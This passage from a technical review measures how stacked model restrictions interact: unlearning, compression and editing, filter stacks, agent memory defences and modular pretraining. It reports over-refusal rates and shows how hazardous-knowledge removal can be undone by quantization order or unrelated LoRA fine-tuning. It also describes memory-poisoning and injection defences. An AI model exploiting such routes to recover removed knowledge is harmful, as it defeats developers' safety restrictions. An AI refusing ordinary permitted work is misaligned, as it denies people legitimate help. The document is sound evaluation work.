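- For unlearning, they used gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on retained text) and RMU. Each removed biology and cybersecurity knowledge together, and the WMDP score is the average for the two subjects.
- For compression, they used SparseGPT and Wanda, which prune, and GPTQ and AWQ, which quantize.
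- For editing, they used fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains small added matrices) and MEMIT (which writes a batch of facts into several layers at once). Each editing result is an average over ten batches of 50 facts.

They measured ordinary usefulness with MMLU and repeated some combinations on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. All these models date from 2023 or 2024.

### Unlearning and compression

The unmodified Llama-3 8B scored 58% on WMDP and 62% on MMLU. RMU alone lowered WMDP to 29% and MMLU to 57%, a collateral loss of 5 points on MMLU. Pruning 25% of the weights lowered MMLU by 1 point with either pruning method, and quantizing to 4 bits lowered it by 2. The table shows RMU combined with each compression method. Kolbeinsson and colleagues didn't calculate the interactions, but these can be calculated from the full results by subtraction.

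| Compression | Order | WMDP | MMLU | Collateral loss | Sum of separate losses | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, 25% pruned | Unlearn first | 28% | 56% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| | Compress first | 31% | 57% | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Wanda, 25% pruned | Unlearn first | 29% | 56% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| | Compress first | 32% | 57% | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | Unlearn first | 27% | 53% | 9 | 7 | 2 |
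| | Compress first | 45% | 58% | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | Unlearn first | 29% | 56% | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| | Compress first | 27% | 55% | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The published scores are whole percentages, so rounding alone could produce an interaction of up to 2 points. Only one row, where GPTQ was applied first, shows a larger interaction. The model kept more of its MMLU accuracy in that row than in any other because the unlearning had largely failed, leaving much of its hazardous knowledge intact (45% on WMDP).

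Nobody has established why RMU failed, but the most likely reason may be its settings. In the search on Llama-3 8B, most settings either had no effect or badly damaged the model, so settings that suit the original weights may easily fail on compressed ones. Another possible reason is that some compressed models had to be decompressed for further training and then compressed again, and the second rounding may have erased part of RMU's change. This explanation is weaker because rounding to 3 bits should erase more, yet RMU still lowered WMDP accuracy to 32% in that case.

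With heavier compression, the order also affects ordinary usefulness. Quantizing to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered accuracy by 16 points alone, so the separate losses from quantization and unlearning sum to 21. Unlearning first lowered it by 20 points, close to that sum, while quantizing first lowered it by 30, which is 9 more than the sum. A model that loses so much accuracy to compression would probably be a poor choice for deployment, but the result shows that an ordinary engineering step can interact strongly with a single restriction.

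When RMU was applied before compression, its effect on hazardous knowledge lasted, and WMDP accuracy was 29% or lower at every level of pruning and quantization tested. Gradient difference was less reliable. It lowered WMDP accuracy to 26% alone, but pruning 45% of the weights with Wanda raised accuracy back to 46%, close to the 50% that a model with no unlearning scored after the same pruning. When SparseGPT pruned the same share of the weights instead, accuracy was 28%. A developer therefore has to repeat the WMDP test after compression, even if the unlearned model passed it.

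The utility results for gradient difference are too erratic to support a firm conclusion. The method alone left MMLU accuracy at 52%. Pruning a quarter of the weights with Wanda afterward apparently raised accuracy to 58%, while quantizing to 8 bits with AWQ instead lowered it to 35%. Since 8-bit quantization had no measurable effect on the original model, the 17-point drop, taken at face value, would be due entirely to the interaction between unlearning and quantization. Gradient difference may leave the model fragile, or separate training runs may have produced very different weights.

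Perplexity was easier to predict, as it was for rank gates. Alone, RMU had a perplexity ratio of 1.004 and Wanda had one of 1.054, which multiply to 1.058. The measured ratio for the two together was 1.061 when unlearning came first and 1.058 when pruning came first. SparseGPT and AWQ also stayed within about 0.03 of the product in both orders. GPTQ did not, and at 4 bits the ratio was 1.80 for GPTQ alone, 2.32 when RMU came first and 1.15 when GPTQ came first.

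### Unlearning and editing

Editing and RMU combined well. The table compares them with combinations that did not.

| Methods | Order | Edit success | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and RMU | Edit first | 96% | 29% | 56% |
| | Unlearn first | 97% | 30% | 56% |
| LoRA and RMU | Edit first | 100% | 30% | 52% |
| | Unlearn first | 100% | 29% | 56% |
| MEMIT and gradient difference | Edit first | 53% | 26% | 36% |
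| | Unlearn first | 93% | 28% | 58% |
| LoRA and gradient difference | Edit first | 44% | 30% | 45% |
| | Unlearn first | 100% | 54% | 59% |
| MEMIT and gradient ascent | Edit first | 0% | 40% | 45% |
| | Unlearn first | 48% | 45% | 49% |

MEMIT and LoRA editing each lowered MMLU by 5 points on their own, and RMU unlearning lowered it by 1. Combining MEMIT with RMU lowered it by 6 points in either order, the sum of the separate losses. Combining LoRA with RMU lowered it by 6 points when unlearning came first but by 10 when editing did. All four runs look successful on edit success and WMDP, so a developer would find the extra 4-point loss only by trying both orders and testing the finished model's ordinary abilities each time.

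The two gradient methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, tended to destroy edits already in the model. Gradient difference damaged the edits much less if editing came second, but editing with LoRA then undid the restriction. WMDP accuracy rose from 26% after unlearning to 54%, nearly the original 58%, although the 50 edited facts had nothing to do with weapons. Kolbeinsson and colleagues overlook this result when they conclude that editing doesn't disrupt forgetting if gradient ascent is excluded. Gradient difference had probably suppressed the knowledge without erasing it, so a little unrelated training was enough to recover it.

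RMU and MEMIT combined well even when the researchers had both methods modify the same layers, with order sensitivity of 0.01 or lower on every criterion. Separate layers therefore can't be the reason they combined well earlier, when RMU modified the third layer and MEMIT the fourth to eighth. The researchers attribute the result to the precision of both methods, since RMU redirects the model's activity only on hazardous text and MEMIT changes only the weights that carry particular facts. That is plausible, but all the edits were on subjects far from the unlearned ones. Correcting a fact about a virus in a model that has unlearned virology would be a harder test.

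### Editing and compression

An earlier workshop paper, *Composing Knowledge and Compression Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, 2024), reported that compression undoes edits faster than it lowers general performance. The larger study found the same, and the loss of edits was usually worse when editing came first. With 55% of the weights pruned by SparseGPT, fine-tuned edits succeeded 33% of the time if made before pruning and 95% of the time if made afterwards. This fits the toy example, where an edit made after pruning could correct for the missing weight.

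The pattern reversed with GPTQ. At 4 bits, edits made by fine-tuning succeeded 79% of the time when editing came first and 44% when quantization came first. For LoRA, the figures were 58% and 21%. With AWQ, also at 4 bits, both editing methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in either order, so the number of bits alone doesn't predict how well quantization and editing combine.

The MEMIT and Wanda example should also be read with some caution, because its order sensitivity of 0.24 came from pruning 25% of the weights, and at 35% the two orders differed by only 1 point. The gap was also 1 point or less on Mistral and Yi, and 5 points on the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B. Order sensitivity was more stable when RMU was paired with MEMIT, Wanda or AWQ, at 0.04 or lower on both Llama and Mistral. The researchers found no workable RMU settings for Yi, and they didn't repeat the pairing of RMU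 with GPTQ, where WMDP scores on Llama differed by 18 points between the two orders. Order sensitivities were small on average in both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 1-billion-parameter one, but that comparison covered only editing and compression, so it doesn't show how unlearning behaves at other sizes.

### All three on one model

The runs closest to a full deployment in these experiments combined Wanda pruning at 25%, MEMIT editing and RMU unlearning on Llama-3 8B. Across the six possible orders, MMLU accuracy ranged from 53.9% to 56.4%, a collateral loss of about 6 to 8 points. Applied separately, pruning and editing each reduced accuracy by 1 point and RMU reduced it by 5, so the sum of 7 points was a good prediction in every order. However, only RMU is a capability restriction, and the pruning and editing were mild, so these results provide little evidence about combining three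 restrictions.

On the instruction-trained version, the orders differed more:

| Order | MMLU | WMDP | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, edit, unlearn | 59.1% | 34.7% | 99.1% |
| Prune, unlearn, edit | 57.6% | 31.5% | 86.7% |
| Edit, prune, unlearn | 54.3% | 27.0% | 94.6% |
| Edit, unlearn, prune | 54.6% | 27.4% | 91.5% |
| Unlearn, prune, edit | 53.8% | 26.4% | 86.0% |
| Unlearn, edit, prune | 54.5% | 26.3% | 74.8% |

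The two orders that started with pruning kept the most ordinary ability and also the most hazardous knowledge. The same was true of the original model. As with GPTQ, part of the apparent gain in usefulness comes from a weaker restriction, so evaluators should compare orders only at similar WMDP scores.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues give conflicting advice on order. Their main results favour unlearning before compression, but their discussion of the three-way runs recommends compressing early, then unlearning, then editing. Following the second recommendation gave 31.5% on WMDP here, well above the four orders that didn't begin with pruning. Editing, then pruning, then unlearning gave the best balance between the restriction and the edits on both versions, but this order contradicts both recommendations. Because the results depend so much on the particular methods, developers would do better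 to test the feasible orders than to follow a general rule.

### Why MMLU is a poor guide

Interventions usually appeared to combine better when measured by MMLU than by their own success criteria. In the SparseGPT experiment, MMLU accuracy was 44% in both orders, even though edit success was 33% in one and 95% in the other. The edits concerned a few dozen facts that MMLU mostly doesn't cover, so losing the edits could hardly have changed the MMLU score.

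A model can also score well on MMLU when the restriction has failed, as happened when GPTQ came before RMU. A developer choosing between the two orders by MMLU alone would have picked GPTQ first, which scored 58%, and deployed a model that scored 45% on WMDP instead of 27%.

MMLU can miss severe damage to a model's general usefulness. After gradient ascent, Llama-3 8B still scored 50% on MMLU, twice the chance level, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text was reported as infinite, meaning that it assigned almost no probability to normal prose. LoRA editing did less damage, lowering the MMLU score by 1 point but raising perplexity from 5.5 to 19.3. An evaluation of a restricted and compressed model therefore needs at least WMDP, MMLU and perplexity, plus edit success if the developer has edited facts.

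### Side effects on safety, fairness and privacy

Collateral loss covers only the ordinary tasks in the retain set. A change meant to reduce one risk can also make another worse, and neither MMLU nor WMDP would detect this. *From Defender to Devil?* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossRiskEval, a framework for finding such effects. Its January 2026 revision examines 14 language models with defences already in place, covering 12 defence methods, including RMU for safety and gradient ascent for privacy.

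They describe a model's risks as a list of nine scores, grouped under safety, fairness and privacy, with higher scores meaning more risk. For a model M and the same model with a defence, M_d, the effect of the defence is

ΔR = R(M_d) − R(M)

One entry of ΔR measures the change in the risk the defence targets, and the others measure its side effects. Meng and colleagues convert each change to a relative change and use a significance test to label it a conflict, a synergy or neutral. For instance, if a fairness defence raised a privacy-risk score from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative change would be 25%, and it would count as a conflict if it was statistically significant.

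Some of the scores can mislead when a defence damages the model. The misuse score is the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't explicitly refuse, so a model that answered every such request with gibberish would get the worst possible score despite helping no one. The safety scores also cover excessive caution, which overlaps with false refusals and is as much a utility loss as a safety problem.

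Side effects were common and often asymmetric. Fairness defences made privacy leaks significantly worse, while privacy defences could have almost no effect on fairness or improve it. Some safety defences stopped models from answering direct questions about private or biased material but increased indirect leaks and biased output. The size and direction of the effects varied with the model and the task.

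Meng and colleagues trace these effects to what they call conflict-entangled neurons, which are neurons in the MLP layers that influence two risks in opposite directions. Suppose one more unit of activity in such a neuron lowers a bias score by 2 and raises a privacy-risk score by 1. A fairness defence that increases the activity by 0.5 then lowers bias by 1 but raises privacy risk by 0.5. They identified these neurons by estimating how much each neuron in the MLP layers contributes to each kind of behaviour and keeping those with opposite contributions. In most cases, the neurons' activity after a defence had shifted in the direction that matched the change in the model's behaviour.

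That agreement is suggestive, but a defence changes many neurons, and others could cause the side effect. Shared neurons alone also don't explain the one-way effects. If fairness and privacy defences both worked mainly through the neuron in the example, each would harm the other's goal, so the defences must also differ in which neurons they change, or by how much.

CrossRiskEval tests one defence at a time, so it measures each defence's side effects but not the combined loss from using several. Its results don't show whether two defences that move the same neuron in opposite directions would partly cancel, or whether two that move it in the same direction would together push a third ability below its threshold.

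## Filters and agent defences stacked around a model

If filters only block requests, a developer can test each one separately and use the results to bound their combined false refusals, which isn't possible for changes inside a model. The bound fails if any layer rewrites the request or alters how the model answers, as some common safeguards do.

### The bound for pure filters

Suppose several filters check the same 1,000 harmless requests, and a request gets an answer only if it passes all of them. If the strictest filter blocks 20 requests, the stack blocks at least those 20. Nor can it block more than the filters' separate totals added together. With p₁ to pₙ as the separate false-refusal rates:

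largest of p₁ … pₙ ≤ stack's rate ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Five filters at 2% each therefore refuse between 2% and 10% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, a request passes all five with probability 0.98⁵ = 0.904, and the stack refuses the other 9.6%:

stack's rate = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

When the baseline is the sum of the rates, the interaction between pure filters is zero or negative. The order of the filters does not affect the total.

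Filters often make the same mistakes, which lowers the total. For two filters with rates p and q, the exact rate depends on the correlation ρ between their errors:

stack's rate = p + q − pq − ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Two filters that each refuse 2% of harmless requests together refuse 3.96% if the correlation between their refusals (ρ) is 0, 2.98% if it is 0.5, and 2% if it is 1. Developers usually want filters that differ, because a second filter is most useful against attacks that the first one misses. But filters that differ may also block different harmless requests, which raises the stack's false-refusal rate.

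The filters' separate false-refusal rates can be combined only if they were measured on the same set of requests. The increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points in *Constitutional Classifiers* was measured on ordinary Claude traffic. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a guard model called LR-Guard wrongly flagged 4.00% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set whose prompts use language common in harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Five filters at 4% would refuse up to 20% of such prompts, or 18.5% if their errors were independent, but probably a much smaller share of ordinary requests. Adding 0.38 to 4.00 would not predict the false-refusal rate on either kind of traffic.

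The bound also assumes that any one filter can block a request. In a staged design, only the last stage can block, so the false-refusal rate can't exceed the share of harmless requests that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless requests and the second wrongly blocks a tenth of those, the false-refusal rate is 0.5%, compared with 5% if the first stage were used alone and blocked everything it flagged.

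### Agents that need many approvals

An agent sends many requests in the course of one task, so it faces the same filter many times. If each step has a probability p of a false block, the steps are independent, and one block ends the task, then:

share of n-step tasks stopped = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of steps stops 39.5% of 50-step tasks. Two independent filters at 1% each would stop 63%. To stop no more than 5%, the whole stack would need a false-block rate of about 0.1% per step.

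Assuming independence is pessimistic because the steps of one task usually concern the same subject, so false blocks tend to cluster in a few tasks. If they clustered completely, a 1% rate per step would stop only 1% of tasks. At the other extreme, if no task had more than one false block, the same rate would stop 50%. The formula also leaves out that an agent may recover from a block by rephrasing the request or using another tool.

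A block changes what the agent does next, so later steps may differ from those in a run without filters. The bound still applies to the share of tasks with at least one block, because until the first block the agent takes the same steps as it would without filters.

### When a layer changes the request

Some safeguards add instructions to the prompt, rewrite it, or change how the model generates its answer. They don't block anything, so any extra refusals come from the model. The model's tendency to refuse can increase unnoticed while it stays below a threshold, just as a margin can shrink unnoticed.

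Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal suspicion score exceeds 1, and a harmless request scores 0.4. Layer A adds a warning to the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before the user's text), and layer B garbles a few characters. Each layer raises the score by 0.4. With either layer alone, the score is 0.8 and the model answers, but with both it is 1.2 and the model refuses. On a set of such requests, the false-refusal rate is 0% with either layer alone and 100% with both.

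The lower limit can fail too. If a rewriting layer removes an alarming but harmless word, a later filter may pass a request it would have blocked in its original form. The stack could then refuse fewer requests than that filter does alone. A filter placed after a rewriting layer receives different text from what the developer tested it on, so the refusal rate measured for the filter alone may not apply.

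### Seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how far the result for a real stack can exceed the prediction from separate tests. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. Four block a prompt when a score crosses a threshold, and the researchers set each threshold to block 1% of 805 general instructions. A fifth is an 8-billion-parameter guard model that classifies both prompts and replies.

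The other two change what the model does. The refusal-priming prompt is a fixed system prompt that makes refusals more likely. The perturbation aggregator makes four copies of the user's prompt, swaps 10% of the characters in each, and has the model reply to all four. It then checks whether most of the replies are refusals or answers, and returns one from the majority.

The false-refusal counts include harmless prompts that the model itself declined. One test set had 100 harmless prompts that the JailbreakBench benchmark pairs with harmful ones. The other had 400 prompts sampled from OR-Bench, a benchmark for refusals of harmless prompts.

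| Safeguards in force | Basis for the decision | Refused, paired prompts | Refused, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model's own refusals | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | Text that the model rates as improbable | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Unusual surface patterns | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | Internal activity near the input | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Majority over altered copies | 20% | 31% |
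| Middle-layer probe | Internal activity halfway through | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | Separate classifier | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Model's own refusals | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, measured | | 83% | 99.5% |

The single rates include the bare model's own refusals. The likelihood and token-anomaly filters blocked none of the paired prompts, so their 8% is the bare model's rate. The two probes illustrate both ends of the bound. The early-layer probe blocked 7 of the 100 prompts and the model refused 8, for a total of 15, so no prompt was in both groups. The middle-layer probe blocked 26 and the total was still 26, so it must have blocked all 8 that the model refused.

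Of the 100 harmless paired prompts, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone. If all seven had been pure filters, the full stack would have refused the same 60. It refused those and 23 others, for a total of 83. The bare model answered 92 of the prompts, and the full stack answered 17.

On OR-Bench, the separate tests predicted a refusal rate of 90%, and the stack refused 398 of 400 prompts (99.5%). That gap is smaller because the refusal-priming prompt alone had already brought the rate to 86%, so it could not rise much further.

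### How much of the loss is interaction

Alotaibi and Ahmed also calculated that the stack would refuse 81% of the paired prompts if the safeguards' refusals were independent, close to the measured 83%. They conclude that overlap between the safeguards would have reduced refusals, but that interactions in the assembled stack offset the reduction.

The 81% overstates what independent safeguards would do, because it includes the bare model's refusals once for each safeguard. A better estimate counts those 8 prompts once and treats only the additional refusals as independent. The refusal-priming prompt, for example, adds 31 refusals among the 92 prompts that the bare model answers. If the 8 original refusals persist under every safeguard, the expected total is:

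1 − 0.92 × (61/92) × (74/92) × (74/92) × (80/92) × (85/92) ≈ 68%

The two filters that added no refusals don't affect this estimate. The separate tests gave 60% rather than 68%, so the refusals added by the safeguards still overlap somewhat. But the measured rate is 15 points above the rate expected if the safeguards acted independently, so the interaction is much larger than the comparison with 81% suggests.

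Most of the evidence points to the two layers that change the model's behaviour, the refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that together these layers cause refusals that neither causes alone, and that they alter the internal activity the probes then read. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with their description of the stack, in which the probes and other input filters run first, on the original prompt. Those filters should therefore make the same decisions in the stack as they do alone.

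The guard model also checks replies, so it could in principle react to altered ones. But when the researchers removed it, the stack still refused 82% of the paired prompts, compared with the 56% predicted from separate tests of the six remaining layers. If the filters ran as described, the extra 26 refusals must come from the combination of the priming prompt and the aggregator. Testing only those two layers together on benign prompts would show whether they do.

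A majority vote could magnify a modest change in the model's refusal rate. Suppose the aggregator used five copies and the model refused each one independently with a probability of 30%. The model would refuse most of the copies 16% of the time, or 68% of the time if a priming prompt raised the probability for each copy to 60%. The model may also be worse at recognising garbled text as harmless, which would increase refusals further.

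When run alone, the guard model refused 26% of the paired prompts, but removing it from the stack recovered only 1% of the prompts. A layer's refusal rate when run alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a developer gains by removing it. A developer who wants fewer false refusals would learn more by removing layers from the complete stack one at a time and measuring the result.

### What the 83% does and doesn't apply to

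Both test sets consist of difficult harmless prompts, so the 83% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% of the general instructions used to set its threshold, but at the same threshold it blocked 15% of the OR-Bench prompts and 26% of the paired ones. Together, the four thresholded safeguards would probably block only a few per cent of general instructions, but Alotaibi and Ahmed don't report how often the whole stack refuses them.

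The paired set is also small, at 100 prompts. The 95% intervals are 74% to 89% for the measured rate and 50% to 69% for the prediction. The gap was identical in three runs, but all three used the same prompts, so the repetition doesn't show that other prompts would give the same result.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training. The bare model already refused 50% of the paired prompts and 88% of the OR-Bench sample, and the stack refused every prompt in both. The predicted rate was also 100%, so the result can't show whether the safeguards interact. Both models have about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023. Newer models refuse harmless requests much less often, which leaves more room for a stack to increase refusals, but they may also be less sensitive to garbled text or a cautious system prompt.

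### Four memory defences on one agent

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) found no such loss from stacking four defences around an agent's memory. An agent with long-term memory extracts facts from a conversation, stores them, and retrieves the most relevant ones to answer a question. An attacker can plant false text that the agent later retrieves as fact. The defences try to prevent this by blocking suspicious text before the agent stores it or withholding suspicious memories afterwards.

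The experiment contained no attacks. The agent used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and processed the first 150 turns of five long conversations from the LoCoMo dataset. It then answered 255 questions. The conversations contained answers to 200 of them, and the right response to the other 55 was to decline. Bhowmik ran every condition three times and changed only the defences between conditions. The accuracy changes below are for the 200 answerable questions, with each conversation given equal weight.

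| Defence | How it works | How often it fired | Accuracy change | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Blocks turns with known attack phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance check | Blocks turns that don't come from the user | 0 of 2,250 turns | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | Asks the model whether each turn is suspicious | 9 of 2,250 turns | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
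| Reranker | Asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | | 9 turns and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, alone or in the stack. But the intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points on either side of the estimates, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The reranker's interval, for example, ran from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

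Bhowmik doesn't attribute the 4.7-point gain to anomaly detection. The detector blocked the same three turns in every run, and each blocked turn changed which memories the agent extracted from later turns. The comparison is therefore between two different memory stores, which can differ by chance. Accuracy on one conversation rose by 6.1 points with sanitization and 9.1 points with the provenance check, even though neither defence ever blocked anything.

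Token overhead was much easier to predict. Anomaly detection made one extra model call for each of the 750 turns in a run, and the reranker made one for each of the 2,550 memories that the agent retrieved. Neither defence replaced any of the other's calls, so their overheads of 1.5% and 3.0% added up to the stack's 4.5%. The sum would be an overestimate if an early defence blocked text that later ones would otherwise have checked.

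### Withheld memories and wrong answers

The reranker did more damage than the accuracy figures show. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it checked, but each question drew on ten memories, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. The bound for pure filters gives a range of 2.2% to 22%, and independent drops would give 20%. Because the reranker checked a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, it tended to drop the same memories repeatedly, an average of 2.4 times each.

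An outside annotator examined 50 of the drops and found that the memory's content justified only 2 of them. Another 22 removed a memory unrelated to the question. The remaining 26 removed a relevant memory, but only 3 of these cases involved a question that the agent answered correctly without the reranker and wrongly with it. An agent with ten memories can often answer from the remaining nine. The loss is hidden, like a reduced margin, and a second defence that withheld different memories could turn more of it into wrong answers.

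This stack was too inactive to test that possibility. Sanitization found no known attack phrase, and the provenance check couldn't have fired on any turn, because LoCoMo doesn't record where turns come from and the system treated them all as the user's. That left two active defences, one of which fired three times per run. Bhowmik acknowledges that defences might interact on traffic that triggers them more often.

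The defences did interact during development, when wrapping them around one another cut off the reranker's access to the memory store and it failed on every question. The failure caused a crash, so Bhowmik noticed and fixed it before the reported runs. A similar fault that produced no error message could have been mistaken for a real utility loss.

An earlier version of the study also reported a 4.4-point loss from the reranker, but it ran the reranker condition on GPT-4o mini and the baseline on Gemini. Switching from Gemini to GPT-4o mini with no defence in place lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two-thirds of the reported loss. Neither that drop nor the remaining 1.5 points was statistically distinguishable from zero.

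### Why the two stacks gave different results

The two studies differ most in how often their safeguards fired. Alotaibi and Ahmed used prompts that resemble harmful requests, and five of their seven safeguards raised the refusal rate on the paired set by 7 to 31 points. Bhowmik used everyday conversations, where the most active defence dropped 2.2% of memories and two never fired, so the defences had few opportunities to interact.

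A block or a refusal in the Vicuna stack leaves the user with no answer, while a drop in the memory stack removes one of ten memories and the agent still replies. Two layers in the Vicuna stack also altered the model's replies to the same prompt. The only comparable effect in the memory stack was that a blocked turn changed the later memories. The Vicuna stack used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the memory stack used a recent commercial system. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

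Even a single agent defence can substantially reduce utility on benign traffic. Bhowmik cites an older result from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks hidden in the data that agents read. With no attack present, GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the benchmark's tasks. Adding an attack detector lowered this to 41.5%, because the detector raised false alarms. The agent lost about 40% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. By the formula for agents, a false-block rate of 5% per step would cause the same loss on 10-step tasks, although the actual number of steps varies.

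### One commercial model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic has published figures for the same large commercial model under different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its output, and the development of advanced AI. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners. The *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, makes a similar comparison.

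The benchmarks in the table cover software engineering (SWE-bench), computer use through a graphical interface (OSWorld) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench). The last column shows how many percentage points lower Fable scored than Mythos.

| Benchmark | Version | Mythos | Fable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
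| OSWorld-Verified | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

The safeguards made almost no difference on ordinary software engineering and computer use. The losses on Terminal-Bench are larger, but the evidence for each loss is moderate. Each Terminal-Bench 4.0 score for version 5.1 has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point difference is about twice its standard error.

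Some of the loss may also be intended. Anthropic says the classifiers for Fable 5.1 deliberately block dual-use cybersecurity work and will also block some harmless requests, because the company chose a wide safety margin. A flagged Terminal-Bench task could belong to either group, so the full difference may overstate the collateral loss.

These products also show how much depends on what happens after a filter fires. When a classifier flags a request, Fable usually hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished the task. The loss is then:

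loss = share of tasks flagged × average drop in success on the flagged tasks

The share of tasks flagged is still an upper limit on the loss, so Fable 5 could have lost at most 20.9 points. It lost 3.7 points. If safeguards made no difference on the unflagged tasks, its score on the flagged tasks fell by about 18 points on average. If every flagged task had counted as a failure, and those tasks were no harder than the rest, Fable 5 would have scored about 70%.

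The flagged share is high for a test of general ability, and the length of the tasks may be part of the reason. If each step had a 0.47% chance of being blocked, 20.9% of 50-step tasks would be flagged. More likely, the flags were concentrated in tasks that involve security, since some kinds of work trigger the classifiers consistently. Rebuilding a program from its compiled form is one of these, so Anthropic reported no separate score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, which tests that skill. Mythos 5 scored 84 to 93% on it and Opus 4.8 scored 79 to 88%, so a fallback to Opus 4.8 would probably have lowered the score by several points. The published comparisons therefore leave out a benchmark where the safeguards would have had one of their largest effects.

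Independent evaluators had to decide how to count flagged tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a flagged API request was refused by default, and an evaluator could either switch on the fallback or score the task as a failure. In Anthropic's coding tool, the fallback was automatic, but evaluators could tell which model had answered only from a separate log entry. Outsiders had no access to Mythos 5, so they couldn't repeat the comparison with and without safeguards.

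Unlike most experiments on combined restrictions, these comparisons give the combined loss but not the loss from each restriction. Fable 5 has several classifiers, and its scores reflect all of them at once. If each classifier checks the same unchanged request and can only trigger a fallback, the share of tasks flagged by at least one classifier can't exceed the sum of the shares flagged by each.

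Fable 5's original safeguard against helping to develop advanced AI changed the model's capabilities while it ran. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of this safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. The company replaced the launched version with the same fallback to an Opus model that the other classifiers use.

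## Removable modules built in during pretraining

During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, a developer can direct each restricted subject into its own small part of the network. The developer can later switch off any combination of these parts. If nothing else depends on them, switching off several should do little harm to the model's other abilities. Filters, by contrast, leave hazardous knowledge in the model, and unlearning and rank gates act on weights that ordinary abilities also need.

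### From gradient routing to GRAM

In ordinary training, every batch of text adjusts every weight, and a gradient determines the size and direction of each adjustment. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masks that block gradients to certain weights depending on the text, so the developer chooses which weights each kind of text can change.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) used such masks to make a model's knowledge of one subject removable. In each layer of a 254-million-parameter model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Training on Wikipedia's biology articles updated only the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Setting those weights to zero after training removed most of the model's knowledge of biology.

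Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds one small module per subject to every MLP layer:

layer output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + … + m_nE_n(x)

The core is always on. Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. The label on each batch of text determines what training does with it:

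- Text on a restricted subject, such as virology, passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the core only with a set probability, called the auxiliary spread.
- General text passes through the core and updates it. With another probability, called core robustness, training also switches on one random module and updates that too.

In the 800-million-parameter model, the auxiliary spread was 0.5 and core robustness was 0.2. With four modules, 80% of general batches therefore ran with no module active, and each module was active in about 5%. After training, setting mᵢ to 0 removes module i's contribution in every layer and leaves all other weights unchanged.

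### Comparison with filtering and unlearning

Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. They score each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of training the ordinary model had completed when it predicted text equally well. A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 0.5 means the ordinary model reached the same performance halfway through training. Small differences in prediction can look large on this scale. If prediction error is inversely proportional to the tenth root of compute, a ratio of 0.94 corresponds to an error only 0.6% higher than the ordinary model's.

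The smallest test used a model with 26 million parameters and two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. The table compares GRAM with models trained on filtered data and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The last column gives the ratio after an attacker fine-tunes the model on a small sample of the removed topics.

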